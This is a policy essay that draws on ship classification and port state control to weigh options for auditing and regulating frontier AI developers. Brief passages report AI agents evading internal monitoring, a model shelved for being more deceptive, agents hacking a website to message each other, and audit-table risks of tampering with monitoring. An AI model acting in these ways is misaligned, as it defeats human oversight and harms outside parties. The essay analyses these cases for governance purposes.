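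Under EU Regulation 391/2009, the European Commission assesses each recognised classification society at least every two years. It can withdraw recognition or impose fines of up to 5 per cent of the society's average turnover from the regulated work. The regulation also forbids a society to depend substantially on one company for its revenue, or to survey a ship if the society has business or family links with the owner.

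### Liability after a sinking

Courts could also give societies a reason to be strict by making them pay when a careless survey leads to a loss, but for a long time they mostly declined to. The owners of the cargo on the *Nicholas H* lost about $6 million and recovered only about $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability the law limited. They sued the society for the rest. In 1995 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that the society owed them no duty of care, even if its surveyor had been careless. The judges feared that such a duty would upset how treaties divided risk between ship and cargo, and would make societies more defensive.

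An American court reached a similar result in 1993, after a cruise ship called the *Sundancer* struck a rock and sank. Its owner sought $264 million from the American Bureau of Shipping, which had charged $85,000 for its work. The court took the gap between the two figures as strong evidence that neither side had meant the society to act as an insurer. These rulings are hard to reconcile with IACS's statement that societies accept legal liability for the accuracy of their certificates.

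The tanker *Erika* was 24 years old when it broke apart off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted a long stretch of coast. It had moved from the French society Bureau Veritas to the Italian society Registro Italiano Navale the year before. In 2008 a Paris court found that the Italian society had been careless in renewing the ship's certificate. The court convicted it of a pollution offence, along with the oil company Total and two people who ran the ship, and held them jointly liable for about €192 million. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

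That same year, an American appeals court rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping over the tanker *Prestige*, which sank in 2002, because Spain had not shown that the society was reckless. A society's liability therefore still depends heavily on where the case is heard.

A 2009 EU directive requires a classification society to reimburse a flag state when a court orders the state to pay for damage the society caused through gross negligence. For ordinary negligence, the two may agree to cap the reimbursement, but the cap must be at least €4 million for deaths and injuries and €2 million for property damage, both small sums compared with the cost of the *Erika* spill.

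There is little direct evidence that these remedies made surveys stricter. The *Prestige* broke up about six months after passing an annual survey by an IACS member, and IACS had already tightened its rules in response to the *Erika*. Bulk carrier losses fell, but over the same years ships became stronger and port inspections more frequent. Researchers also lack a good comparison group because IACS members class nearly all large ships. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the rules closed particular routes to an easy certificate.

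### How much an AI auditor would have to take on trust

AI auditors are only beginning to work out such rules. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor must rely on what the company says. The costs in their paper are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
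| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote use of several versions of a model, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs |
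| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

At level 1, an auditor might spend three weeks examining a model and report no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor could repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that managers had followed the release procedure. A hull survey falls between levels 2 and 3. The surveyor works from samples, but can demand to see more if the samples look bad.

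The rules on independence are stricter than those in shipping. Lead auditors may not own shares in the company they audit, former employees must wait before auditing it, and payment may not depend on the findings. At level 3, someone other than the company must pay for the audit. Classification societies depend on fees from owners and shipyards, so they would not meet this requirement.

Several of the paper's authors work for organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that assess AI and would benefit if audits became common. Even so, the paper doesn't oversell audits. It treats a level 1 audit as a starting point that some other professions would not call an audit.

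### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers began letting outside assessors work inside their companies in late 2026. Anthropic committed to this in September and gave METR what it calls employee-like access in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's risk staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data or model design, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes these terms.

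OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access. The programme OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It covers four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". The table compares two of the arrangements with a ship survey.

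| | Classification society | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Every part on the survey list, and more if the surveyor finds defects | Broadly the same as Anthropic's own risk staff | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Reports go to the owner, the flag state and the ship's file | METR publishes; Anthropic may redact set categories | Transluce publishes; OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
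| Payment | The owner pays | Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should not depend on it financially | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Power to refuse | Can withhold or withdraw the certificate | None | None |

The AI assessors have a stronger right to publish their findings than ship surveyors do. They need it because publicity is the only pressure they can apply, whereas a surveyor can withhold a ship's certificate.

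Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI has not released, but the public will not learn what it finds. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mandatory inspection before release would deal almost entirely with unreleased models, so a regulator would at least have to receive the full report too.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public is essential.

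*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo on an unusual condition attached to its conversations with OpenAI staff. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. The condition guards against gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over its employees' evidence.

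Goodfire will analyse the inside of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Shipping rules are meant to keep a classification society from designing what it certifies. An AI regulator would need a similar rule to separate helping a developer fix a model from judging whether the model is safe.

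Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step but argues that it breaks Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes it as much more restrictive than Altman had offered.

Access of this kind can reveal problems that tests on a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells its skills in this field, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) supports it. Two researchers with deep access spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents.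 They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring and discovered that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a form of training by trial and error, though it now does.

### What METR could and could not conclude

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how far an outside inspector can currently get. METR had seen examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but could not rule out a higher risk because it was not confident that its methods would have detected one.

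A surveyor who measures a frame at 10 millimetres knows roughly how wrong the gauge might be. METR had no similar error estimate for its own methods, so its agreement with Anthropic is much weaker evidence than a signed survey. If release had depended on the review, a regulator would have had to decide whether "probably low, but we might not have noticed otherwise" counts as a pass, and it would not count under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer.

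An earlier review shows what evidence METR had before it had staff inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence including five passages missing from the public version of a risk report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published that review in two versions, the second of which anticipated changes Anthropic was going to make to its report. A shipowner can likewise repair a frame while the surveyor is still on board. Fixing problems during an inspection is good as long as the record shows what the inspector first found, so it helps that METR published both versions.

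METR has also tried inspecting several companies at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The exercise covered a fixed month and was not tied to a model release, so it was closer to a ship's annual survey than to an inspection before release.

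In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes without qualification that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms. The right to publish without a veto answers part of the complaint, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Lloyd's Register dealt with social ties by moving its surveyors from port to port, which is hard to copy when most AI developers and the people who can inspect them live near San Francisco or London.

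### Licensed private regulators

A law could stop the company from ending the arrangement. Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The government would set the outcomes regulators must achieve, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks that use AI. Each regulator would choose its own methods, and the government would audit the results and could refuse a licence to any that fell short. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a regulator would oversee.

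Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies that have the skill lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. They propose that governments set the acceptable level of risk and private regulators write the detailed rules. They also expect these regulators to operate worldwide, with a licence from each government, much as classification societies already work for many flag states.

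Hadfield and Clark expect competition among private regulators to produce better and cheaper methods of inspection. The two London registers are a warning, since competition between them coincided with worse ratings and less trust. But no government audited those registers, and government audits are central to Hadfield and Clark's plan. The proposal therefore depends on whether a government could tell a good private regulator from a lax one.

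A government could probably judge licensed regulators by their incident records for frequent harms such as fraud, but doing so for rare disasters is much harder. Suppose a regulator oversees five developers for ten years, and each developer has a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident in any year. The chance that the regulator finishes the decade with a clean record is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. A laxer competitor that allowed the annual risk to double to 4 per cent would still have a clean record 13 per cent of the time. A government that waited for incidents could easily renew the wrong licence. It would have to judge regulators by near misses and by repeating a sample of their inspections, as the European Commission's inspectors do when they visit ships to check a classification society's work.

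### Few developers and few inspectors

A large classification society has thousands of ships on its books and can lose one owner's business without serious harm, while an AI auditor might have only five possible clients. Auditors in other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. With clients of equal size, an auditor would need at least seven to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10 per cent. There may not be that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI might have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other work.

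Inspectors are scarce too. The same paper estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of frontier AI from outside the companies, and that Apollo Research had a staff of 15 to 20. If Apollo was still that size in November, the six people it had at OpenAI were at least 30 per cent of its staff. A law that suddenly required level 2 audits of every frontier developer could leave auditors little choice but to be less thorough.

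Money is less of an obstacle. In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The two investments together would pay for about 2,000 audits at $1 million each. But much of the money would come from a company under inspection, and Accenture's main business includes helping clients adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators may see.

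AI auditors could also face the *Sundancer* problem, earning a million-dollar fee while risking billions in losses. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors would refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which need it most. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warn against freeing both the auditor and the developer from liability. A possible compromise is the EU's approach to ship classification societies, which makes them fully liable for gross negligence but caps their liability for ordinary mistakes.

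### Whether insurers could drive AI inspection

Insurers created ship classification without waiting for a law, and they might be able to do the same for AI. An insurer that has to pay for accidents wants an accurate inspection, so the insurer would be a better choice than the developer to pay for it. Insurers could charge more to cover unaudited models, which would give businesses that use AI a reason to choose audited ones. Brundage and colleagues note that one company, AIUC, has already proposed an underwriting standard that takes audits into account. They want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover.

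Insurers would find it much harder to price the risk for AI developers than for ships, because there are far fewer developers. An insurer with 1,000 ships, each with a 1 per cent chance of sinking in a year, can expect about ten losses a year, and in most years will have between four and sixteen. It can set a premium, see whether surveyed ships sink less often, and adjust the premium. An insurer that covers five AI developers at the same level of risk would have no claims in 95 per cent of years. It would learn almost nothing about the risk from those years, and then a single claim might exceed all the premiums it had collected. The risks might not be independent either, because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model and suffer from the same fault on the same day.

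Some insurers have moved to exclude harm from AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to everyday failures of AI products than to the fundamental uncertainties of frontier development. A developer that sells nothing to the public may not need insurance to stay in business, and would then feel little pressure from insurers.

An insurer also has no financial reason to pay for inspections that would reduce only the losses above its policy limit. If the policy covers up to $1 billion, a $100 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $1 billion one. Yet preventing those larger losses is the main reason for governments to inspect frontier AI. Shipping has a milder version of this problem, since a hull insurer pays for the ship but not for the harm to the crew's families.

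A government could get much of the benefit without insurers by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the auditors itself. Good evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

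The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. The rechecks also required something definite to measure in the chimney. AI auditors could recheck security controls, logs and repeatable tests, but would find it harder to recheck a colleague's judgement that a model is unlikely to misbehave.

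## Who can stop a ship, and who could stop a model

An inspection protects people only if someone can act on the result. Two governments can stop a dangerous bulk carrier. The flag state can refuse the certificates the ship needs to trade, and the port state can detain it. For AI models, this power still lies mostly with the developer, although several governments are trying to change that.

### Certificates and detention

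The flag state can refuse or withdraw a ship's certificates, and a ship without valid certificates may not sail. The burden of proof is therefore on the owner, and nobody has to show that a ship is dangerous in order to stop it.

Under SOLAS, an officer inspecting a ship in a foreign port must accept its valid certificate unless there are "clear grounds" for believing that the ship's condition does not match it. Badly rusted hatch covers or a missing survey file could be enough. The officer may then inspect the ship in detail and detain it until the owner has dealt with any serious defects. If the port state delays a ship unduly, it owes the owner compensation.

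A port officer sees much less than a surveyor. The officer may have only a few hours on board, often with cargo still in the holds, and cannot put up scaffolding to measure the frames. But the owner neither chooses nor pays the officer. A port inspection mainly checks whether the flag state and its classification society did their work.

### Open registries and performance lists

That check matters because owners can choose their flag. An open registry accepts ships whose owners have no other connection to the country. The owners may pay less tax and can hire a crew from anywhere, and the country collects fees. A registry that enforces the rules strictly may lose ships to one that doesn't, just as a strict classification society may lose clients.

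Port states share inspection results through regional agreements. Fourteen European maritime authorities signed one, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), in 1982. As *IMO and the safety of bulk carriers* explains, a ship normally visits several countries in a region, so officers who share records let few bad ships through without wasting time on good ones. Members of a similar Asia-Pacific agreement, the Tokyo MoU, inspected 19,980 of the roughly 30,000 ships that operated in the region in 2025, according to *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025*.

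The Paris MoU also publishes a white, a grey and a black list of flags. It rates every flag with at least 30 inspections in the last three years, and treats a detention rate of 7 per cent as the dividing line. Because a flag with few inspections could exceed 7 per cent by bad luck, the black list starts somewhat higher, at

*Np* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*Np*(1 − *p*))

detentions, where *N* is the number of inspections and *p* is 0.07. A flag whose true rate was exactly 7 per cent would cross this limit only about 5 per cent of the time.

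Palau's ships, for example, had 517 inspections between 2023 and 2025. The formula gives a limit of 46 detentions (36.2 + 0.5 + 9.5), and Palau had 60. Cameroon did far worse, with 44 detentions in 138 inspections, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The current lists have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black, according to Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained*.

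A flag's rating affects all its ships, because it helps determine how often port officers board them. This gives careful owners a reason to leave a bad registry. The Paris MoU can also ban a ship after repeated detentions, and it recorded 19 bans in 2025 (Paris MoU, 2026).

The IMO audits the flag states themselves, and its members have had to accept these audits since 2016. Auditors check whether a government has put the treaties into national law and supervises its ships properly. Port states can use the findings to decide which ships to inspect.

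A performance list would be hard to copy for frontier AI because there would be so few inspections. If five developers each released two major models a year, together they would generate 30 inspections in three years, the minimum the Paris MoU needs to rate one flag. Regulators would have to judge a country's supervision by examining how it works, as the IMO's auditors do, because the results would take too long to accumulate.

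### Losses under existing rules

The IMO had several new measures for bulk carriers in place or in preparation by 1994, yet ships kept sinking. In May that year, its Maritime Safety Committee considered why, and in the resulting circular, MSC/Circ.656, it blamed the losses on "inadequate implementation and enforcement" rather than a lack of standards. The IMO asked governments to do more as flag states and port states. That September, its Secretary-General, William O'Neil, told European ministers that more port state control could prevent accidents, according to MarineLink's *IMO Secretary-General Calls For More Action On Bulk Carrier Safety*.

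The IMO's confidence came partly from what followed its 1991 resolution, which mostly urged governments and owners to apply existing standards. Bulk carrier losses fell to two within the next year. *IMO and the safety of bulk carriers* infers that weak enforcement caused at least some of the earlier losses. The inference is reasonable, but one good year after two exceptionally bad ones is weak evidence.

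The circular was also only partly right, because better enforcement would have caught many corroded frames but could not have saved a ship like the *Derbyshire*, whose hatch covers met the rules. Three years after the circular, governments decided that existing standards were not enough and adopted chapter XII.

Australia showed that one port state can drive old ships away from its own ports but can't stop them from trading elsewhere. It tightened its inspections after accidents to old bulk carriers that had visited its ports. Owners responded by moving ships to the Atlantic, where inspections were apparently less strict. Capesize ships are bulk carriers too large for the old Panama Canal. Lloyd's List counted nine transatlantic voyages by capesize ships at least 20 years old in the first nine months of 1989, and 152 in the same months of 1993. *IMO and the safety of bulk carriers* concludes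 that at least some owners knew their ships would fail an Australian inspection.

Australia's inspections probably don't explain the whole increase. Shipyards had built few bulk carriers of this size by 1969, so hardly any could have been 20 years old in 1989, and many more would have reached that age by 1993 wherever they traded. A better measure would be the share of old capesize ships trading in each ocean before and after the change. Still, a strict port protects its own trade without making the crews of ships that move elsewhere any safer.

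Regional agreements reduce this problem within regions but not between them, and detention rates still differ widely. The figures below are for 2025 and come from IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern in Paris MoU*, the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*, LMITAC's *PSC detentions* (2026), IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* and the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026).

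| Inspecting authorities | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea MoU | 5,117 | About 347 | 6.78% |
| Paris MoU | 16,474 | 688 | 4.18% |
| Tokyo MoU | 35,546 | 1,255 | 3.5% |
| United States | 8,999 | 77 | 0.85% |

The rates do not show which inspectors are strictest, because a high rate may result from worse ships, tougher officers or a better choice of ships to board. Similarly, bulk carriers accounted for 268 of the 425 detentions of ships classed by ClassNK, according to IIMS's *Fire safety and ageing ships signal PSC compliance pressure*, but we can infer little about their relative safety without knowing how many bulk carriers ClassNK classes.

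China carried out 139 of those 425 detentions, more than any other country. Governments with poor political relations can inspect each other's ships because they have agreed on the rules and can point to a physical defect, such as a hole in a bulkhead. AI regulators have no agreed test for models, so a developer's home government could easily regard another country's refusal to allow a model's release as protectionism.

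### Home states and market states

A frontier developer's home state resembles the flag state. It can pass laws that bind the company, send inspectors to its offices and forbid a release. A country where the developer wants to sell resembles the port state, since it can make safety a condition of selling there.

The market state has less power over a model than the port state has over a ship. A detained ship cannot sail elsewhere, but a developer can leave one country and keep serving the rest of the world from the same data centre. Driving a model to other markets would also do more harm than driving away a ship, because a model that is unavailable in Europe could still help someone in another country attack a European power grid, whereas an old ship that moves from the Pacific to the Atlantic no longer endangers anyone in Australia.

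A developer can't change its home country as easily as a shipowner changes flags. Reflagging a ship is mostly paperwork, but a frontier developer would have to move hundreds of researchers and secure access to large data centres. A new company, however, could choose a country with lenient rules from the start.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that combines the two layers and would certify states rather than companies. Each state would supervise its own companies, so developers would not have to show their secrets to foreign inspectors. Certified states could refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

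Under one version of the plan, a state would have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. This is meant to solve a common problem with treaties, where each government waits for another to punish an offender because the punishment also hurts the country imposing it. If the restriction is already law, governments have to make an effort to avoid enforcing it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could break down if an important market left.

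Aviation provides the closest precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards. If a country does not, the agency can bar its airlines from the United States. A government can also act alone after a crash. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh after a Russian airliner that had taken off there crashed in the Sinai desert, and other countries could consider that decision when making their own.

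Trager and colleagues also want participating states to borrow a "no undercut" policy from existing export controls, so that a buyer refused by one country cannot go to another. Shipping had no such rule across oceans when the old capesize ships moved to the Atlantic.

An officer can see a ship arrive, but customs officials cannot tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a pump. Another difficulty is that the plan requires the leading AI powers to accept each other's certificates. Trager and colleagues note that these states' interests diverge more on AI than they did on nuclear weapons or aviation.

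The plan also has no close equivalent of port inspection. Port officers inspect ships even when the flag state has a good record, but under jurisdictional certification a market state would mostly trust the home state's supervision. It would be sensible to let market states test a sample of certified models themselves and share the results, as members of the Paris MoU do with ships.

### What governments can block now

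The European Union has the clearest legal power over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them. A model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it. It can then request that the developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

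A developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model in the EU, and the Commission must find grounds before it can intervene. The AI Act therefore works more like port state control than like a flag state's certificate.

American state laws are weaker in this respect. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53 does this, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but includes no power to block a release. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on written safety plans and incident reports. In November 2026 California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

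*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Congress has not yet passed a law that lets the government block a model, but members have put forward three serious proposals. The details below come from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

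| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from three House members, one of them a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organizations | No release without approval |
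| FRONTIER Act, revised | Put forward by Representative Lori Trahan, without the Republican who co-led the original | Independent verification organizations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Most of that bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the delay is less serious because the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

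None of the three would override stronger state laws, unlike several proposals from earlier in 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would have created a power to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a House draft that led to the original FRONTIER Act, would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the House draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

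Shipping depends on common rules, but those rules are a minimum, and Australia did not have to wait for other port states before it inspected ships more strictly. Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws want one set of rules for the whole country. A federal law that set only a minimum would still let states go further, as Australia did.

### Who has to prove what

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines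 its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is.

The MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on the developer, who could not release a model without approval, just as a ship cannot sail without a certificate. Anthropic's draft would put it on the government, which would have to meet a higher standard of proof to stop a model than a port officer must meet to stop a ship. The officer needs only clear grounds to inspect and a serious defect to detain, and doesn't have to go to court first.

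Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts Righetti, who assumes governments will have to prove danger and wants tests that would persuade any policymaker, with Miotti and Wasil, who think developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety. The review also quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. If so, a regulator that required proof of safety could not approve any model, but it could rarely block one if it had to prove danger itself.

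Shipping avoids this dilemma because an owner can prove that a frame is thick enough. An AI regulator could instead set pass marks for particular dangers and require the developer to meet them. Approval would mean that a model had passed those tests, but it would not prove that the model was safe. An emergency power to halt a model on reasonable suspicion would cover dangers the tests missed. Compensation for unjustified delays, as in SOLAS, would discourage careless use of that power.

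Any such system also needs enough inspectors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a release requirement is effective only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. Without them, officials would have to delay every release or approve models they had barely examined. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might get faster and more independent testing by doing it itself than by building up a private testing industry.

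### When the developer refuses

The best-known recent decision to stop a frontier model came from its developer. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

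The decision shows that a company can stop a commercially important release because of its own tests, even when competitors are close behind. It also suggests that companies could bear a legal requirement, since the delay before the next version was short. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. It could have released the model anyway without breaking any federal licensing law.

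Good shipowners also keep unsafe ships in port. Regulators created certificates and detention for the owners who don't. One developer's restraint is likewise little evidence of what another would do with the same results. A law could require developers to report every model they shelve for safety reasons, along with the tests it failed. Inspectors could then look for the same faults in other companies' models.

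Shelving a release also does not necessarily take a model out of use. Staff can keep using it inside the company unless the developer or the law prohibits this.

### Models that stay inside the company

Port state control applies only to ships that visit foreign ports. SOLAS generally covers international voyages and exempts bulk carriers that sail only on the North American Great Lakes, so their safety depends on American and Canadian law. Likewise, a market state has no leverage over a model that its developer uses only internally, so the home state has to supervise it.

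Internal use can be dangerous. In September 2026 Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hacked into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without saying so. Developers also use their models to speed up research on the next generation. Hashim and colleagues report fears that a model could soon train a more powerful successor on its own, possibly before any outsider has inspected either one.

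Current laws only lightly regulate developers' internal use of their models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's AI Act mainly applies once a company puts a model on the market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

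The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring tests before internal deployment as well as before release. The main objection is that developers produce many versions of a model during training and constantly try them out, so an inspection before every use would halt research. Regulators would have to choose a trigger that engineers could recognise, such as the point when a model is allowed to change the company's code or start experiments without a person approving each step. A model that only answers questions in a closed test could be inspected later.

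Military systems are a further gap. The EU's AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exceptions across the countries it studied. SOLAS also exempts warships, but a warship is rarely also a cargo ship, while a developer may supply the same underlying model to an army and to the public. Inspecting the civilian version would cover part of the risk, as long as the findings also held with the military version's tools and safeguards.

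### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then run them. No port state can detain such a model, because blocking one copy leaves the others available. A market state can ban the model, but it cannot prevent people abroad from using the model against the state's citizens. The home state therefore has to inspect the model before the developer publishes the weights.

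Other governments could require websites that distribute weights to check for a certificate, and cloud companies to refuse to run uncertified models. These rules would stop many ordinary businesses from using an uninspected model. They would be less effective against criminals, who could share the files privately and run them on their own machines.

Controls on computing power work better for training models than for running them. Trager and colleagues propose licences for data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for their chips, report customers who train frontier models and turn away unlicensed developers. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. A model with a trillion weights occupies about two terabytes, so it could run on ten chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, a hundredth of the number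 in that example.

Even for training, the proposed thresholds leave a gap. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity. A thousand chips would then take about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence for the model. A developer could therefore train a model that needs a licence in a data centre that needs none. It could also split the work among several small data centres, a risk that Trager and colleagues recognise. Regulators could lower the data centre threshold, but they would then have to supervise many businesses that never train frontier models.

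Chip controls can also be evaded. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China through the firm Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, according to Hashim and colleagues. Trager and colleagues suggest registering each advanced chip under a unique identity, which would make missing chips easier to notice.

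These measures would still be worth having, because training a new frontier model takes many more chips than running an existing one, and few companies make the chips. Countries that control the supply could refuse to sell to a home state that lets developers publish dangerous weights without inspection. Its developers would then find it harder to train their next model, although people could still use copies of models already published.

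## Design rules and how they were chosen

Surveys and detentions cannot make up for a weak design rule, as the loss of the *Derbyshire* showed. The IMO's main design rules for bulk carriers are in SOLAS chapter XII, which governments adopted in 1997 and rewrote in 2004.

### Surviving a flooded hold

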